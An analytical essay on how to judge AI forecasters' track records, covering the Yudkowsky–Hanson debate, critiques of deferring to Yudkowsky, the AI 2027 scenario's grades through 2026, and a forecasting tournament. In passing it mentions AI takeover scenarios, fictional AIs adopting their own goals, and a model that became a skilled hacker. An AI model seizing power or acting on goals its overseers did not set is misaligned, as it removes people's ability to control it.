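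Christiano thought Hanson's timeline was even worse. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, then extrapolated. One researcher, Melanie Mitchell, put progress on reasoning by analogy at 5%, which implies another 380 years at the same pace. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind she had studied, and it got nine right.

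But Christiano did not think Yudkowsky had clearly won. Leading AI projects already cost billions of dollars, and improvements came mostly from scale and engineering. The idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked, if anything, less likely than in 2008. Yudkowsky had also expected AI to pass quickly from mediocre human performance to excellent, but in many fields the transition was proving slow.

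| Question in the debate | What had happened by 2022 | Whose view it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI learn from ordinary text? | Language models did | Yudkowsky |
| General methods or many specialised parts? | Similar networks worked in many fields | Yudkowsky |
| Is human-level AI centuries away? | Progress made this look unlikely | Yudkowsky |
| Do computing power and data matter more than insight? | Both were central to progress | Hanson |
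| Could a tiny team do it? | Leading projects were large and growing | Hanson |
| Can one project outgrow the world? | None had | Unresolved |

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, disputed the point about team size. He recalled that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released its language model GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and said nine of them could probably have made most of the same progress. Christiano agreed that fewer than ten people had built GPT-2, but replied that it was nowhere near taking over the world. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on the list of GPT-4 contributors. Habryka accepted this as counterevidence and said he had moved away from his earlier view, though he still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders.

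The verdict depends on how a scorer divides up the questions. If each resolved row in the table favours either Yudkowsky or Hanson by 2 to 1, Yudkowsky leads three rows to two, and the total favours him by 2 to 1. If the scorer splits "computing power and data" into two rows and "a tiny team" into two more, one for people and one for money, the same evidence puts Hanson ahead four rows to three, and the total favours Hanson by 2 to 1. Both calculations are wrong anyway, because the rows are not independent.

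Davis warned that explaining why a worldview was "less surprised" by events it had not predicted is barely harder than rationalising the worldview in the first place. Such an explanation is a claim about a likelihood ratio, and the person estimating both probabilities already knows the outcome. Hindsight bias will tend to raise the probability that writers think their own side gave to what happened. Even people with no stake in the result disagree. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's 2008 views look better than Hanson's overall, while Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has published criticisms of the arguments for AI risk, thinks Hanson's side fits the past decade better.

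### Garfinkel's case against deferring

In June 2022, Garfinkel published the best-known criticism of Yudkowsky's record, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay about how to "die with dignity", and Garfinkel thought it was frightening newcomers mainly because of who had written it.

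Garfinkel's two clearest examples are old forecasts. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel thought that in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky was far too confident that a little code and computing power could transform the world economy, and gave weak reasons for this, such as the small size of the human genome. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had important gaps.

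Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He used "track record" loosely to mean a selection of bad misses. How much those misses show about Yudkowsky's judgment depends on the set of predictions Garfinkel chose them from. Suppose an ordinary bold thinker's big predictions fail badly 20% of the time and an overconfident one's 50%. A critic who searches 100 predictions by either thinker is almost certain to find two bad failures, so finding them is almost no evidence of overconfidence. If the critic instead takes the four predictions that guided the thinker's whole career, the chance of at least two bad failures is 18% for the ordinary thinker and 69% for the overconfident one, nearly four times as high.

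Garfinkel later explained that he had first meant to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's work, an impression he had formed from reading old documents. He chose the examples that came to mind first, then realised he could not show that they were the central ones. He also wrote that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it, and that he might remove one of the more technical examples. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic, confident predictions. Habryka objected that the two clear failures came from the same early period, which makes them weaker evidence about the later stages.

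A stranger objection was that a failed prediction of extinction should not count against the person who made it, because people can only look back on such a prediction if it failed. Another commenter replied by imagining two captives tied up in a room, one of whom says that a device there has a 50% chance of exploding every minute. The commenter argued that after 12 hours without an explosion, the other captive should trust him less. The objector largely conceded the point. In any case, the nanotechnology prediction also failed on a point that does not depend on survival, since the technology did not appear by 2010.

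### Youth, originality and the word "track record"

Habryka thought that bringing up the nanotechnology essay was like criticising someone's old school essays. He recalled believing as a teenager that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Yudkowsky had also publicly disowned his early work. Garfinkel replied that most teenagers with strange opinions do not found an organisation to act on them, and that Yudkowsky's old prediction, that a new technology would soon kill everyone, closely resembles his current one. One commenter sensibly argued that it is reasonable to discount a prediction because it is 20 years old, but not because its author disowned it after it failed, since that would let everyone erase their mistakes.

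It is a better defense of Yudkowsky to say he learned from his mistakes than to say he disowned them. His defenders cite his long writings about his youthful errors as proof that he learned. Garfinkel found that those essays were mostly about why Yudkowsky had taken so long to see the danger of AI, and could find nothing about what Yudkowsky had learned from predicting the wrong dates.

Yudkowsky's early AI dates could also come to look better. Habryka read the range from 2005 to 2020 as a forecast made with about 70% confidence, which left a 30% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2020. A sceptic who put that chance at 95% would have been ahead by about 3 to 1 when 2020 ended. But Kokotajlo guessed that Yudkowsky's views around 1999 implied about a 15% chance of such AI between 2025 and 2030, when even the more sensible people of the time would have said 1%. If it arrives in those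 years, the comparison will favour Yudkowsky by 15 to 1. His reasons for the early dates would be no better than before, since his team's plans failed.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo offered a broader defence, arguing that a "mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. Effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo thought this was stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but did not think this made his probabilities reliable. He imagined someone who in 2020 put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Most people raised their own estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine, but those estimates stayed far below 50%, and the forecaster might still have been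 badly overconfident.

Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, then argued about whether Yudkowsky's exact estimate of the risk from AI matters. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put it at 99.99%. At that figure, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. At 50%, it matters in one out of two. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's considered figure was nearer 95%, which still makes pandemic prevention ten times less valuable than at 50%. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted to correct for that and then give his general view substantial weight. The number matters to a donor choosing between pandemics and AI, but much less to a researcher looking for neglected problems, and for that purpose Yudkowsky's early warnings count in his favor.

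Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, accused Jotto999 of a double standard. When Yudkowsky pointed to successes without probabilities attached, Jotto999 objected that they were not a track record, but Jotto999 approvingly shared a post in which Garfinkel listed failures of the same kind and called them one. Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's post was not a proper forecasting record either, but that if someone implies he has been good at anticipating events, it is fair to point out things he got wrong. That is reasonable, since misses can rebut a claim of near-perfect foresight. But showing that someone forecasts worse than his rivals would require the same critic to search the rivals' writings just as hard, and nobody had done that for Hanson or Christiano. Bensinger's objection to calling Garfinkel's list a track record is fair, and it applies equally to Yudkowsky's list of successes.

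### Judging the arguments first

Some readers objected to the exercise itself. One wrote that it was bad form to challenge Yudkowsky's credibility instead of his arguments, particularly when he had set them out at such length. This objection has some merit because, in Baron and Hershey's terms, a reader who can see all of a forecaster's reasoning has less need to use outcomes as clues to it.

Most people can't follow all the arguments about AI risk or don't have the time. Garfinkel said that if he had only ten hours to form a view about a risk from nanotechnology, he would not want to ignore the views of people who had already studied it. Reputation also affects which arguments people read. One commenter said he would probably have skipped Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster if a stranger had posted it. Others may read the arguments on both sides and still rely on Yudkowsky's judgment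 of how to weigh them, and his record could help them decide how far to trust that judgment.

Deference can also make one opinion look like several. A commenter noted that Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, agreed with Yudkowsky about the risk and deserved attention too. Someone replied that this added little independent evidence, because a person who disagreed would probably not have become MIRI's director. Bensinger wanted effective altruists to defer less to everyone, Yudkowsky included, and to build more models of their own. He compared researchers who argue about whom to trust with investors who assume that the market is always right. If every investor assumed that, prices would stop containing information. Bensinger's advice is good for specialists, but it does not help a newcomer who has to decide soon how worried to be.

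### What 2025 and 2026 changed

Recent events have strengthened both sides' best points. Hanson's forecast of centuries looks even less plausible now than it did to Christiano in 2022. General-purpose language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which supported Yudkowsky's view that general methods would beat collections of specialised parts. The result also gave him a win to weigh against his two lost bets.

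Yudkowsky's picture of a small team in a basement with a secret insight has fared worse. Google and OpenAI did equally well at that Olympiad, and neither fits that description. The computing power behind the leading models has also kept growing, which strengthens Garfinkel's criticism that Yudkowsky underrated its importance. Yudkowsky's errors from 1999 and 2001, which Garfinkel also cited, are no less wrong than before.

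AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research, which is closer to Yudkowsky's loop of self-improvement than anything that existed in 2022. Christiano said in 2022 that AI tools that made programmers more productive fitted Hanson's story better, partly because companies were selling them to everyone instead of keeping them for themselves. Companies still sell such tools, but they also hold back their strongest models, so that reason has weakened. The central question of 2008, whether one project would outgrow the world, remains open. Yudkowsky never gave a date for this, so each year that it doesn't happen is only slight evidence for Hanson.

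## AI 2027 and the changing verdicts of 2025 and 2026

Unlike Yudkowsky, who never dated the event he warned about, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors put dates on their predictions in *AI 2027*. In the 20 months after its publication, people called the scenario far-fetched, vindicated, abandoned by its authors and finally too slow. They made all these judgments before the deadline for its main prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027.

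### A scenario, a most likely year and a median

Kokotajlo published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. Late that year OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research, and the same training makes it a good hacker. AI automates much of the company's coding in early 2026, and China combines its AI projects in the middle of the year. In March 2027 the company starts using AI systems that outperform its best programmers, and superintelligence follows within months. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

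*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its story as a best guess, but also as one of many possible futures. Lifland explained in an interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that on the big questions, such as timing and whether governments would get involved, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely, then filled in details they thought individually unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the fictional AIs adopt. Even ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all coming true, so a detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in full.

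The title also misled people about the date. Suppose a forecaster is predicting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work. She gives it a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. Her most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is in 2029. She gives a 75% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. If it does, that outcome will favor the forecast of someone who had put that chance at 97% over hers by only 1.3 to 1.

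When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They added a note about this to the scenario's website in November 2025.

### From the launch to the reported retreat

Some of the first critics had worked on the project. The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the authors' models before publication and adapted them to make its own forecast. It expected superhuman coders in about 2032, later than the authors did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. FutureSearch wrote in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the scenario "felt farfetched to us at the time".

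Others attacked the method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons had been growing exponentially. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a blog post, used *AI 2027* as its main example of people justifying short timelines with straight lines on graphs. Two of the scenario's authors replied that their predictions did not rest mainly on METR's data. Another critic examined their timeline model in detail, and the authors conceded that a graph they had shared did not show a typical run.

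OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it a letdown after more than two years of anticipation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that making language models bigger would not produce general intelligence, had expected this, and many commentators gave him credit. How much credit he deserved depends on how surprising the letdown was for people who expected fast progress. If they would have given it a 30% chance and Marcus 60%, the letdown favours his view over theirs by 2 to 1. But *AI 2027* itself described agents in 2025 as unreliable and little used, so its authors could reasonably have given a disappointing launch nearly the same chance as Marcus did, which would put the ratio close to 1.

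Within weeks of that launch, an outside reviewer reached the opposite verdict. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", because everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September. The reviewer noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Six months of real time had also covered only five months of the story. If that 83% pace continued, the one-month delay would grow, and an event due at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2028.

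AI 2027's authors moved their own dates later during 2025, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. The milestones in the table differ. An "automated coder" is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets roughly the same standard for research.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
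|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

GPT-5 explains little of the change in forecasts during 2025. Lifland changed his forecast in July, before GPT-5's release, because of corrections to the timeline model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Kokotajlo cited better models and progress that was slightly slower than he had expected.

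Newspapers noticed the later dates in the winter. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that some articles had made its forecasters sound confident about 2027, and that several had compared their old most likely year with a new median. In Kokotajlo's case, that mistake adds about a year to a real change of two and a half years. Some articles also attributed to him an output based on Lifland's more conservative assumptions. The project admitted that it had not displayed the old medians or new modes very prominently, so it was partly responsible for the confusion.

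The real change was still large for a nine-month period, but it looks smaller next to Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. His median was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. The supposed retreat returned his median to roughly what it had been five years earlier.

Then the dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, moved Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder up to mid-2028. According to FutureSearch, the time horizon was now doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. If the number of doublings still needed is unchanged, that shortens the wait by 27%. In January Kokotajlo expected to wait almost four years, so the faster doubling alone justifies moving his date about a year earlier. He moved it about a year and a half, partly because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 impressed him. The size of this update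 was reasonable, but part of the new evidence came from a revision of METR's test suite, which changed the measurements of existing models.

FutureSearch observed that the AI 2027 authors had drifted towards its more conservative forecast during 2025 and then "snapped back". A reader could have concluded in January that the sceptics had been right, and in April that the authors had. Neither conclusion would have rested on a resolved forecast, because no superhuman coder had arrived and the disputed dates had not yet passed. A forecaster who changes their mind has usually learned something, so the change is some evidence about the world, but it does not settle who was right.

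### The authors' grades for 2025

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction it estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means the world was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast.

Company valuations show how such a multiplier works. In the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. Counting from early April, this took six months instead of the scenario's two and a half or so, which is roughly 0.4 times the predicted pace. The authors' own figure was 0.44.

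| Quantity | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Far behind: the score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | Slightly ahead: about $20 billion against $18 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | Behind: 0.44 |
| Coding time horizon | On pace (1.04) by one comparison, behind (0.66) by another |
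| Speed-up of software research from AI | Far behind: 0.17 |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace, with great uncertainty about the largest training run |

Two of these grades depend heavily on the starting point. The authors got 1.04 for the time horizon by comparing it with a central path from their 2025 model, and 0.66 by comparing it with the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The second comparison is fairer to a reader who saw only the graph, but the authors published both, so readers can choose between them.

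The 0.17 for research speed-up reflects an error about the starting point more than about the trend. By early 2026 the authors thought that in April 2025 they had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original figure for the spring, which made the pace look very slow even though growth since then had been similar to what they expected. The error still matters for a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development.

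The headline figure was 65%. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions would have been 75%, and their median was 84%. The headline figure is lower because the authors averaged within categories first and then across them, so the seven predictions about computing power, nearly half of the total, counted as only one category.

If the computing predictions averaged 0.95, the other eight must have averaged 0.58 for the overall mean to be 0.75. If there were five categories and the other four also averaged 0.58, the average across categories would be (0.95 + 4 × 0.58) / 5, or 0.65. These inputs are only an illustration, but they show that the weights alone can account for the gap.

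The choice affects the forecast as well as the grade. In the scenario, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. Stretching the story from its April 2025 start gives these dates.

| Method | Pace | Start of that period | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across categories | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
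| Median of 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The AI Futures Project moved its own estimate even later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The reason for giving computing power less weight is sound. The main uncertainty about AI timelines is how capable a given amount of computing makes a model, and capability can be tracked directly. Many of the computing predictions also overlap, so counting seven of them separately would repeat the mistake of treating correlated forecasts as independent. The lower weight made the authors' grade worse, which is some reassurance about their motives, and they published a spreadsheet that lets anyone apply other weights. Still, they explained the weights alongside the results, and publishing them with the scenario would have removed the doubt about their motives.

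The scenario's authors judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be about right. Coding agents had taken off, while general-purpose assistants struggled to find users. The race was closer than they had written, with the leading American company at most two months ahead instead of three to nine. They marked some passages as easy, such as one on how companies train models to follow written rules, which was already true at publication. A commenter asked how they could grade the gap between companies without saying which company was ahead.

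### New grades, a tracker and a former critic

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added a note to its February post, raising its estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the details in August and put the pace between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and method used.

Part of this improvement may have come from changing which predictions were graded. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company, for lack of data. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it is wrong for judging the forecasters, because a track record includes every resolved forecast, even after newer data becomes available.

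The authors acknowledged other misses. Their largest error was on how much the public would care about AI, because the survey they had chosen showed no progress. They later wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters who grade themselves will more easily find faults in a measure after it has given them a bad result. They also found little sign that China had consolidated its AI projects, as it does in the story's mid-2026 chapter, or that companies had reached the level of security described there. They thought the early 2026 chapter on automated coding had held up very well, and that Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted.

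In spring 2026, a tracker whose maker has no connection with the authors sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions as follows.

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's maker combined the first three rows into 27 of 53, or 51%. The figure rises to 61% without the predictions that nobody could test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones too. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. All four percentages come from the same judgements, so a percentage means little without its denominator. The maker also thought growth in computing had mostly fallen behind, while the authors had graded it mostly on pace.

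The tracker found that predictions about security and government were coming true sooner than those about raw capability. FutureSearch had noticed something similar in April. In AI 2027, a model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic had just reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic restricted the model to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps a powerful model to itself in the story.

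FutureSearch's other parallels were looser. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or influence inside the project. In February 2026 the US defence secretary labelled a whole company, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk" after it refused some military terms, though a judge later blocked the designation. Both involve politics turning against safety, but they have little else in common. FutureSearch admitted that it could not measure how many details were right and noted that China had been largely absent.

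It called the resemblance "unnerving" but moved its median forecast for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031. The small change was reasonable because the Mythos report was good evidence about hacking but much weaker evidence about whether research bottlenecks would persist.

### The verdicts of autumn 2026

Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, during OpenAI's pause in training from 20 September to 1 October. The pause made warnings about AI look more serious, but it was poor evidence about forecast dates, because a company can stop training for safety reasons whether progress is fast or slow.

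The scenario's revenue predictions provided better evidence. They had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was then earning at an annual rate of around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the previous 18 months, using the authors' own range of 70% to 90%.

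Marcus did worse in Todd's account. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted great progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. If "pure fantasy" meant a 1% chance, that is a serious miss. But Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027. On that reading, the event favours Todd over Marcus by 7 to 1, and it counts against almost everyone else too. It should lower trust in Marcus's judgement of AI's mathematical ability much more than trust in his doubts about its reliability in everyday work.

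The largest swing followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff had worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

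Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

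Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Eighty per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 brings the figure to about 1.7.) By this measure, they wrote, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

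At the 75% pace from August, the world would have been about five months behind the scenario by November. The November figure put it five months ahead, but that figure covered only how much AI was speeding up AI development, whereas the August one averaged many quantities. The difference between them therefore does not represent ten months of extra progress in a single season. A measure closely related to the November one had been the furthest behind in February. If the figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, the speed-up due to AI falls to about 1.3.

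The report also counted against the forecasters' model. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Someone who trusted that model would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 24 to reach even odds. METR's estimate, with its wide range and hidden evidence, might not be that strong. The forecasters instead concluded that the model was wrong and started looking for the reasons. They may well be right, but readers who gave the 2025 scenario credit for the METR report should also count the August 2026 forecast as a bad miss in the other direction.

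Others changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. They and the AI Futures Project were all responding to the same METR report, so their changes of mind are not three independent pieces of evidence. Press coverage was now the opposite of January's. Croxton's (2026) *'I was seriously wrong'* ran under a headline saying that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

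Mowshowitz thought people were right to move to earlier dates, but that many were doing so late. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing faster progress for months, so an outside report that supported their claims should not have been such a shock. He also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His view seems a better reading of METR's report than treating it as a sudden discovery. METR's independence made the companies' claims more believable, but readers who already believed them had less to learn from the report.

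In METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But models were much weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has long been sceptical of fast timelines, said he was not surprised.

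The next day, Naam (2026) criticized the forecasters' charts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing them with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI did real work inside the companies. Extrapolated to September, METR's chart implied that AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. He also found that the length of real tasks AI could complete was growing much more slowly than the scenario implied.

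Naam's comparison and the claim of being "five months ahead" can both be accurate, because a company might develop AI faster with tools that still fail at most long, messy tasks. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to succeed at those tasks, so his data is a good reason to doubt the earliest dates. Naam acknowledges possible objections, including that some tasks in the data were impossible and that Anthropic, which had published less, might be far ahead.

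By late November the disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggested. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capabilities would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure were exactly 50%, the event would favour his forecast over Erdil's by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. Erdil also made predictions that will resolve sooner, including that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

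## Superforecasters, experts and trend lines after AI beat their forecasts

Few readers can judge whether Kokotajlo's timeline is better than Erdil's, so many trust a method instead, such as asking superforecasters, polling people who work in the field or extending a trend line. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested all of these. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

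### Four surprises about AI

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Four of the questions were about the Mathematical Olympiad and three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
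|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts scored 1.9 bits better than the superforecasters on the Olympiad result alone. That is nearly twice Yudkowsky's gain over Christiano from the same event, although the experts' 8.6% was hardly better than Christiano's losing 8%. A forecast of 50% would have beaten the experts' by a likelihood ratio of 5.8 to 1.

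If the four questions were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, or six bits. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, and with a correlation of 0.5 they count as only 1.6 independent questions. At an average of 1.5 bits per question, that gives 2.4 bits, or about 5 to 1. This correction is rough, but 5 to 1 is closer to the truth than 65 to 1.

The superforecasters and experts also both made these predictions before ChatGPT existed. That doesn't excuse the superforecasters relative to the experts, but it matters when comparing either group with people who made their predictions later.

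### The rest of the tournament

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The superforecasters did much worse than the experts on AI but drew level overall, partly because scores are averaged over 38 questions. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% earns a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% earns 0.84, but that gap of 0.12 adds only 0.003 to the average. Treating all four AI questions as yes-or-no forecasts would put the experts ahead by about 0.025, so the superforecasters would have had to make up roughly that much on the other questions.

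Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

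AI and climate experts both expected faster technological change in their fields than superforecasters did, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of the AI experts' lead may therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field rather than from superior knowledge of AI, though two fields are too few to be sure.

Individually, neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This helps the no-change rule in the same way it helps Sempere's forecaster who always put the chance of a pandemic at zero. But the rule would have missed all four AI results, so a good average score is no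 reason to use it on AI.

Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but if nearly everyone underestimates the same thing, as happened with AI mathematics, the median will too.

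Expertise still helped. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile.

### Have superforecasters forfeited their authority on AI?

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is among those who think superforecasters' views on AI deserve little weight. They argue that people should defer to someone who has a good record in the field in question, or who has passed a selection as demanding as the one that produces professional mathematicians. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, and they did badly on questions about AI. Forecasting AI may be less like forecasting elections than like predicting the best move in a chess game, which nobody would ask superforecasters to do.

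Critics add that the superforecasters they have talked to knew little about the arguments for AI risk. Some reasoned that new technologies have rarely caused extinctions, which is relevant only if advanced AI resembles earlier technologies. These accounts are a good reason to read a superforecaster's explanation before accepting the forecast. They are weaker evidence about superforecasters as a group, because they come from a few conversations and the critics judged the replies by their own views of AI.

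Superforecasters' poor record on AI is the stronger part of the case against them, but it doesn't justify ignoring them altogether. Suppose a reader in 2022 favoured superforecasters over experts on AI by 2 to 1 because of their earlier successes. The Olympiad result alone should shift those odds to 1.9 to 1 for the experts, and all four AI results, corrected for correlation, shift them to about 2.7 to 1. Ignoring superforecasters would require odds more like 32 to 1, the result of multiplying the four likelihood ratios as if they were independent.

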